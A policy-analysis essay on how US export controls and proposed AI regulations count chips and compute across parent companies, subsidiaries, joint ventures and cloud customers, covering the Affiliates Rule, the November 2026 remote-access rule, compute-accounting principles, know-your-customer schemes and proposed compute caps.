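BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers and small orders. How it treated a buyer depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so a Chinese company couldn't get better terms by buying through a subsidiary in Japan.

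BIS measures chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, this gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The Diffusion Rule let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Large cloud companies needed far more. Those based in the United States or its closest allies could apply for a status called universal validated end user, which let them build data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to limit where they put their chips. The table applies those limits to a US company with a million H100e.

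| Location | Limit | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% of the company's total | At least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the United States and its closest allies | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

Suppose the company has a subsidiary in Malaysia with 60,000 H100e, which is 6% of the group's total and within the limit. If the subsidiary counted only its own chips, 100% of them would be in Malaysia, and it would exceed the limit however few it had. If the parent counted only its own chips, none would be in Malaysia. The percentages therefore make sense only when the chips of the parent and all its subsidiaries are added together.

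A group can break a limit of this kind without adding any chips in the restricted country. If the group sold 200,000 of its Texas chips, its Malaysian share would rise to 7.5%, which is over the limit. The limit also favoured the biggest companies. A group with 100,000 H100e could put only 7,000 in Malaysia, a tenth of what its larger rival could.

No company ever had to meet these limits. The rule's main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The replacement BIS promised, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It controls access at particular data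 centres and shipments to particular countries, and drops the special status for cloud companies.

BIS still uses a percentage to limit some direct sales to China. Licence terms published in January (Federal Register, 2026) limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. This limit counts chips by destination, so it excludes any that a Chinese company's subsidiary uses in Malaysia.

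### The Affiliates Rule

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive US technology. It had about 3,400 entries in September 2025, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Until then, the restrictions did not apply to a listed company's legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed the subsidiary too.

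The Affiliates Rule, which BIS introduced on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or through other companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a third. The rule covers the third company because the stakes add up to 50%, even if the two owners are unrelated.

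If the second company held 19%, the total would be 49% and the rule wouldn't apply automatically, even if the two listed owners appointed every director, because the test is ownership, not control. An exporter that knows the listed owners have 49% should still look into the buyer more carefully. If it knows that a listed company has a stake but can't find out how large, it must resolve the question or get a licence before shipping.

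When ownership passes through a chain of companies, the test applies at each link. Suppose a listed company owns half of Y, and Y owns half of Z. The listed company's economic interest in Z is only 25%, but JD Supra's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains that Z is covered, because Y is covered and owns 50% of it. If Y owned only 20% of Z and another listed company owned 30%, Z would still be covered, because the two stakes add up to 50%. But if the first company's stake in Y fell from 50% to 49%, Y would no longer be covered and its 20% of Z would no longer count. Z's total would drop to 30%, so Z would not be covered either.

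The Affiliates Rule applies the restrictions to everything a company buys if listed companies own at least 50% of it, and to nothing if they own less. It therefore never divides a shipment of chips among shareholders. It also leaves out companies in the United States, even those that a listed company owns completely.

Estimates of how many companies the rule would reach vary widely. The data company Kharon expected it to reach thousands of subsidiaries, according to Reuters, while Liu (2025) suggests tens of thousands in the CNN report *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*. China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the rule and demanded that Washington withdraw it. A trade lawyer told Reuters that listed companies might restructure to escape it.

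Selling a business can take it out of the count. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, Huawei sold its smartphone brand Honor in 2020 to a consortium that included the Chinese government. A US congressional report cited the sale as a possible case of evasion. But if Huawei sold all of Honor, Huawei's ownership no longer brings Honor under the 50% test, even if the companies still have other ties.

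The rule had been in force for only six weeks when the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, in exchange for China suspending its export controls on rare earth minerals. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match a longer trade truce. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS hasn't said whether it will change the rule before the suspension ends. As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended, and its future probably depends more on the trade talks than on any argument about how to count subsidiaries.

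During the suspension, BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict. In late November it put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that chips would be diverted. It also listed Megaspeed's subsidiaries, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, listing Megaspeed alone would have covered any foreign subsidiary in which it owned at least a 50% stake.

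### Headquarters and ultimate parents

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" that has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered because of its parent, even if neither company is on the Entity List.

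This test and the 50% test can give different results for the same company. Suppose companies A and B have a joint venture headquartered in Malaysia. A is a Chinese company on the Entity List with no parent of its own, and B is a Malaysian company that is not on the list.

| Who owns the venture | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|
| A 51%, B 49% | Covered | Covered |
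| A 50%, B 50% | Covered | Unclear |
| A 49%, B 51%, but A appoints most directors | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| A 30%, another listed Chinese company 20%, B 50% | Covered | Unclear |

The third row depends on whether a company can be an ultimate parent through control alone. In the November 2026 rule, BIS tells exporters to find out whether a data centre's customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in the restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) takes this as a sign that BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs, which supports the broad reading. But A and B's 50-50 venture has no obvious single parent under either reading, so an exporter would be wise to ask BIS before supplying it.

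### Renting chips outside China

For years, US export controls applied to chips but apparently not to the computing they did for customers in other countries. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. It took the same position in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could, or at least believed it could, rent one in Malaysia.

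National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, and that data centres in those countries rented computing power to Chinese companies. Import figures can't show how much of the growth came from renting, since some of the chips may have gone on to China and others may have served local or Western customers.

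The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes Chinese AI firms using advanced chips remotely in data centres in other countries. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, identifies ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as the biggest customer of DayOne, a Singapore data-centre operator. DayOne was once the overseas arm of GDS, a Chinese operator, and now also has American and Japanese investors. These details don't show how many US chips ByteDance uses at DayOne's sites or who owns the chips.

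DayOne also rented 18 MW in Malaysia to Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary. That is enough power for about 12,000 H100s. A site like this can involve a landlord, a cloud company that rents the space and fills it with chips, and a customer that rents the chips, each with a different parent in a different country. The day after BIS listed Speedmatrix, DayOne began telling its lenders that it was ending the contracts.

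### How the November 2026 rule counts rented chips

BIS now restricts rented compute through a new control and a new interpretation of its 2023 control. Both depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

The new control requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for companies from the restricted countries. That is 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and the H100s would need only about 1.1 MW of power. The threshold is much too low to single out frontier model developers. At 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take about 220 days to reach the EU's training threshold and six years to reach California's and New York's.

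The older control has no minimum number of chips. BIS now says that chips are "for" a Chinese company if the company bought them, directly or indirectly, or if it is the data centre's main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. The table shows how the controls apply to a customer that has a Chinese parent and rents H100s in a data centre outside the United States.

| H100s at the site | H100s the customer rents | Customer's share | New control (758 or more) | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it (over 50%) |
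|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 67% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 500 | 25% | No | No |
| 2,000 | 800 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | Yes | Yes |

The 12 million TPP threshold measures capacity, and the published descriptions mention no minimum rental period. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it but gets 36 times as much computing.

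BIS applies the threshold to each data centre, or to a group of linked data centres that share work as a single system. If a Chinese company's subsidiaries rent 500 H100s at each of three sites, the count is 1,500 if the sites are linked and 500 at each site if they aren't. The ultimate-parent test determines whose compute BIS is concerned about, but unlike the Diffusion Rule, it doesn't produce a worldwide total for the group.

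It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. Suppose four unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests that the rentals add up to 1,200 chips and need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to a single company and advises operators to track the total for each customer group. On that reading, none of the four rentals needs a licence. BIS's text refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others, so the cautious choice is to add the customers together.

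Renting through another company doesn't change the count. If a Singapore startup rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company, the chips count as compute provided for the Chinese company. The EU has a similar rule about training a model on another company's behalf, but BIS's explanation also covers a customer that provides models to a Chinese company, even if the Chinese company had no part in the training. A developer with thousands of business customers might therefore have to check whether any of them has a Chinese parent.

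The use of the chips matters only for one exemption, which covers compute that serves only a commercial recommender system (one that ranks or suggests content or products) and that the supplier reports to BIS. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose videos for its users, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them for a chatbot. Chips can easily switch between these uses, as Meta's do, so BIS would need evidence of how the customer used the chips as well as how many it rented. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for recommender systems after 90 days, which contradicts the exemption.

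A data centre can need a licence even if its chips arrived legally years ago. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, so an operator that starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary needs permission even though no chip has moved. Operators that were already renting out that much have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. None of this applies to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported.

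### The owner's parent and the user's parent

The same rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly what it shipped and to whom. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must name the parties' ultimate parents.

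BIS in effect counts chips by owner when they are exported and by user when they are rented out. Two data centres on the same street in Malaysia can therefore face different rules. A local company needs a licence to buy 5,000 H100s, while a Microsoft subsidiary can buy the same chips without one if it files a monthly report. But if the Microsoft subsidiary then rents 1,000 of them to a ByteDance subsidiary, its exemption doesn't cover the rental, because the control on remote access has no exception for US operators.

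### Should rented chips count as the parent's?

BIS argues that rented chips should count as the parent's because controls on shipping chips are otherwise easy to get around. BIS (2026) says it aims to align protections for remote access with those for physical shipments. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary bought 1,000 H100s, the exporter would need a licence, but BIS's earlier advice suggested that nobody needed one if the subsidiary rented the same chips in the same building. Either way, the subsidiary could train the same model and give it to its parent.

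This is a good argument for looking at users, but a weaker one for treating rented chips exactly like purchased ones. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to, but neither can easily recover a chip that is already in Shanghai. BIS's licensing policy partly reflects this difference. BIS will consider applications to provide remote access case by case, but it has a presumption of refusing most direct sales to Chinese companies.

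Industry's practical objection is that suppliers have to know their customers' customers. An exporter must obtain a data centre's records of who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or doesn't know, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need. The firm sells advice on such problems, but this one is real, because a data centre that rents to a cloud company may have no right to ask who uses the cloud company's chips.

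WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule, because the law it relies on covers exports and BIS had long said that providing computing capacity wasn't an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access through the cloud. The bill had some support from both parties but hadn't become law by 18 November 2026. A company challenging the rule could reasonably cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that BIS didn't already have this power.

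BIS's new reading of the 2023 control is even more open to challenge. BIS says the control always covered chips for a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company, and it has asked companies that violated the control to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these past arrangements contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have some reason to feel misled, since BIS could have stated its interpretation in 2023.

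Host countries have reason to object, because the licence requirement puts their companies at a disadvantage to American ones at home, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia has moved towards closer supervision. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help Malaysia count the chips in each building, but it would still need customer records to identify the parent companies using them.

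## Proposed rules: counting by project, by company group or by cloud customer

BIS can find out who uses rented chips only if cloud companies ask their customers. Researchers proposed such checks in 2023 to find large training runs and close gaps in export controls. Some other proposals would make developers add up everything they spend on a model, while others would regulate any company that spends enough on AI.

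### Everything a project uses

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting a model's cost and compute. Under its definition, a developer can consist of several legal entities in "formal partnership". If A and B sign a contract to train one model and each supplies 0.8×10^26 FLOP, they count as one developer with 1.6×10^26 FLOP. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether one controls the other or how much compute each "used", the word that makes California's law unclear in this case.

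The paper doesn't define a formal partnership, and the term needs limits because C also has a contract with the joint venture, though only to rent out machines. The paper defines a developer as whoever undertakes to create the model, so it makes sense to leave C out and treat its chips as something the venture bought. By the same reasoning, SpaceX and Cursor became one developer when they began building models together, while SpaceX and Anthropic remain separate developers however many chips Anthropic rents.

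Developers would count the compute behind their own work, their purchases and their partnerships, but not the compute behind models and datasets that anyone can download for free. Casper and colleagues support this exemption because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into a free resource, and because everyone else can use it too.

The exemption creates a loophole. A could train a base model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP and publish it, and B could download it and add another 0.8×10^26 FLOP. To prevent this, regulators could still count the compute used for anything the same developer released shortly before work on the new model began, for example in the preceding six months. Partners with a contract count as one developer, so A and B would have to report 1.6×10^26 FLOP. They could still avoid this by waiting seven months or by cooperating without a contract. Waiting is a disadvantage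 when models improve this quickly, but an informal understanding avoids that delay and is hard to prove.

Purchases are difficult to convert into compute. Suppose A pays B $33 million to generate training data with B's model. At $3.30 per H100e-hour, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the money would buy 10 million H100e-hours, or about 2.5×10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation. If half the price is B's profit, the figure falls to 1.2×10^25. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate, but they also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger regulation. A knows from the invoice what it paid, even if it never learns how many chips B used.

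### Failed experiments and discarded models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by large AI developers, published narrower guidance in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the guidance would count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches (versions of a model that the developer tried and dropped). Casper and colleagues would count all of these, as well as preparing the data and training any "teacher" model used to train the final one. Their main exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable.

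The choice of method can determine whether a joint run crosses a threshold. When A and B's venture discards 40 days of experiments, the narrow method gives 0.9×10^26 FLOP and the broad one gives 1.6×10^26. The gap can be much larger with distillation. In the earlier European example, the Commission leaves out the 10^26 FLOP that A used to train its private parent model. If A and B were partners, Casper and colleagues would add that compute to the 5×10^24 for B's smaller model, for a total of at least 1.05×10^26.

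Their main example of a misleadingly low count is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The developer had used a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, to improve V3 but left R1's training cost out of the total.

A broad count is harder to game but much harder for partners to calculate. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can estimate the compute used in its final run. The compute used in discarded experiments can't be estimated from the finished model, so A and B would each need the other's logs. An experiment that improved three models would have to be divided among them or counted three times. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, so counting all of it could raise its models' totals as much as tenfold. A legislature that adopted the broad method would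 therefore need to raise the 10^26 threshold to keep covering roughly the same models.

Casper and colleagues admit that grey areas will remain. They would require an itemised, auditable report that explains every estimate and exemption. A report covering both A and B could show what each contributed, although the principles don't settle which of them would have to write it.

### Counting what a company spends

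Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by looking at the company's spending. Their sample law covers an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending on failed experiments counts, and no one has to decide which model they belonged to. They offer the wording as an illustration and say a law could use a different amount or count only spending on compute.

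The sample text doesn't mention affiliates, but elsewhere Ball and Ramakrishnan write about regulating "closely related groups of entities" and discuss a developer that splits its spending among several companies to stay under the limit. They think courts could handle this with methods from other areas of law. Courts sometimes ignore the legal separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat companies run as one business as a single employer, and banking law has tests for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be easy to spot because few companies work at the frontier.

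These methods suit a single business presented as several, but not A and B, which are separate companies. Suppose A and B together spend $1.2 billion a year on one model. The sample law would cover a venture they formed to spend the money, but it would cover neither company if each spent $600 million under its own name. In that case, a court would have no sham company to look behind. Ball and Ramakrishnan's conclusion mentions "related entities acting in concert", and a law that included those words, as New York's nearly does, could cover A and B together.

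Spending is also an uneven measure of compute because labs pay different prices. At $1 per H100e-hour, which is probably more than Google DeepMind pays, $1 billion buys a year's use of about 114,000 H100e. At Anthropic's $3.30, it buys a year's use of about 35,000. A lab inside a chip-owning company could therefore use over three times as much compute as an independent lab before reaching the same spending limit. Discounts from a cloud partner that is also an investor would have a similar effect.

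In 2025, California's expert working group on frontier AI raised a different objection, warning that company-wide measures can catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, commented on the group's draft report and agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are preferable for now. The objection is strong against a test based on revenue or number of employees, which could catch any big bank, but much weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, because a bank that is only trying out AI won't spend $1 billion a year developing general-purpose models.

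Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about missing smaller developers whose models become dangerous as the technology spreads. They also suggest a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. That would restore the link between coverage and compute, but a regulator would again have to decide who trained a shared model.

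### What a cloud company can see

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes customer checks for cloud companies, modeled on those in banking. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model, and tell the government about any that matched a high-risk profile.

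A cloud company can calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute from its bills. C billed the venture for 64.8 million H100e-hours, which at full speed would be 4.6×10^26 FLOP, so C knows the run can't be larger than that.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, C would also have to identify the venture's beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of a company or have substantial control over it. C would trace A's and B's 50% stakes to the people behind them. If five unrelated people owned 20% each and none had substantial control, C wouldn't have to identify any of them. C would have to ask about sublessors too, which matters when the customer is itself a cloud company.

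In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied what providers can already measure, partly by interviewing six of them. The table applies the findings to C and the venture.

| Question | What C can find out |
|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips? | The customer's name and payment details, some of which a determined customer could fake |
| How many chips, and for how long? | Yes, from billing records that the customer can hardly alter |
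| Are the chips training a model or serving users? | Probably, from patterns in power use and network traffic |
| What model is it, and what data does it use? | Not without access to the customer's code and data |
| How much compute do A and B use on other clouds? | Not without help from the other providers |
| Who will get the finished model? | Only if the customer discloses it |

Whether a customer is training a model is less certain than what its billing records show. Software has identified types of AI work with about 95% accuracy in research tests, but the researchers mostly created the test workloads themselves, as Heim and colleagues note. Heim and colleagues also think a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

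The biggest weakness is that each provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing. Suppose the venture trains at C for 45 days and then moves to another cloud for 45 more. Each provider sees 0.8×10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold. C could still notice that the venture was computing fast enough to pass 10^26 in 56 days, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record speed as well as totals. But if the venture rents 15,000 H100e from each cloud for all 90 days, neither provider sees a rate that would reach 10^26 in that time.

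Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that hiding a frontier run this way would be difficult. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to divide its run among more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above existing models. This is a good argument about very large runs, but it doesn't apply to the venture, whose run is only 1.6 times the threshold and could stay below it by using two providers.

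Cloud companies could detect training runs split across providers by sharing customer records, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this among competitors. They want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. Banks have the same problem with customers who break up large payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. US banks filed few reports until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase, which suggests that reporting rules need enforcement.

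Customer checks are weakest when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google can count the chips that DeepMind uses, but it has an interest in what it reports. Heim and colleagues see a similar risk in close partnerships, and suggest outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers. SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from renting chips to Anthropic, so it may be less independent than their rivalry suggests.

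### The US proposals of 2024

The US government began building a scheme like this under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a very large model. A presidential advisory committee criticised the plan to check all foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee was concerned about privacy, competitiveness and whether the checks would stop cyberattacks.

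The proposal didn't cover American customers, so C would have had nothing to report if A, B and their venture were all American. The order instead required developers to report their own large runs, and in September 2024 BIS proposed requiring those reports every quarter. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to keep records on domestic frontier developers as well, so that the government could check what the developers reported.

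Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Customer checks returned in the November 2026 rule on remote access, but only for data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third. The size of the revision shows that outsiders know little about rented compute without the providers' records.

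### Limits for each developer

Proposals to limit each developer's compute gained prominence in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all said AI development needed to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted independent evaluators inside the companies and limits on the rate of progress.

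The AI Futures Project, a research group, has since published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would let each company use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research and development (work that makes AI more capable). Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year.

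Such a cap depends heavily on which chips count as the company's. The table applies the cap to Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025.

| Company | Narrow count | Research allowance | Wider count | Research allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | DeepMind's share, 1.58 million H100e | 237,000 | All running chips, 3.42 million | 513,000 |
| Meta | The lab's share, 996,000 | 149,000 | All running and rented chips, 1.8 million | 270,000 |
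| OpenAI | Its own fleet, 1.74 million | 261,000 | Also Microsoft's chips that serve OpenAI's models, 2.18 million | 327,000 |

Companies have a reason to claim less compute under a fixed limit and more under a percentage limit. Under a percentage limit, Google could more than double DeepMind's research allowance by counting the chips that run search, advertising and its cloud business. A rule about affiliates that closes a loophole in a fixed limit could therefore open one in a percentage limit.

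Under the accounting described on the proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company would log every job in chip-hours, with its purpose and who ran it, and convert the hours into a common unit such as the H100e. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then verify them. Dean and Larsen list "external compute" among the evasions that worry them most, because it can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They recommend that each report state outright that the company isn't doing this.

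If A and B's venture does only research, it breaks a 15% cap if a regulator treats it as a company. If nobody counts the venture, A and B can each use their full allowance on their own research and do more through the venture. Adding the venture's chips to its owners' totals would prevent this, provided that the auditor also adds the venture's research to theirs.

Partners could also hide research by buying services from each other. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could use another company's public models for its own AI research. Suppose researchers at companies A and B use each other's models, each group taking up 50,000 H100e of the other company's compute. If both companies log this as serving customers, their research totals will omit 100,000 H100e. An auditor with access to both companies' logs could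 match the accounts, but one who saw only A's records would probably miss the research.

Lifland argues that auditors must check both that the compute they can see is being used as the company reported and that the company has no other compute. The second check is harder with partners, because the missing chips may be in someone else's accounts. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

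The developers may not be free to agree on a cap among themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

### Counting under an international agreement

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with US rules and extend them to other countries later. Several groups have drafted ideas for an international agreement, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include a register of where chips are, five include reports on how companies use them, and only two would make cloud companies check their customers.

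*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its training limits per run. Joint projects are therefore easy to count, because the venture's run is 1.6×10^26 FLOP however many partners it has. Finding the runs is harder. The agreement would prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, which about 56 H100e could do in a month at 35% utilisation, and a customer that small would hardly stand out in a cloud company's bills.

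A cap on the chips each party owns would be much simpler to check. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors could ask for declarations of ownership and then search for large undeclared clusters, without checking how the chips were used. But this is the owner rule again, so it would barely constrain OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer near its cap could rent more chips.

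In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that auditors also check how compute is used. They would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The challenges could reveal a hidden run but not who it was for, so the auditors would still need the customer's name. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies might eventually do their frontier training in one joint project. This would make it simple to attribute compute used within the project, but not compute used outside it.

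All of these methods require inspectors to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones.

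Partners could take advantage of that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each, and suggests that a government might accept the extra cost, perhaps 30%. Each site would be about half the size that satellites can reliably detect. Even with a 30% loss of efficiency, the 20 sites together could pass 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.
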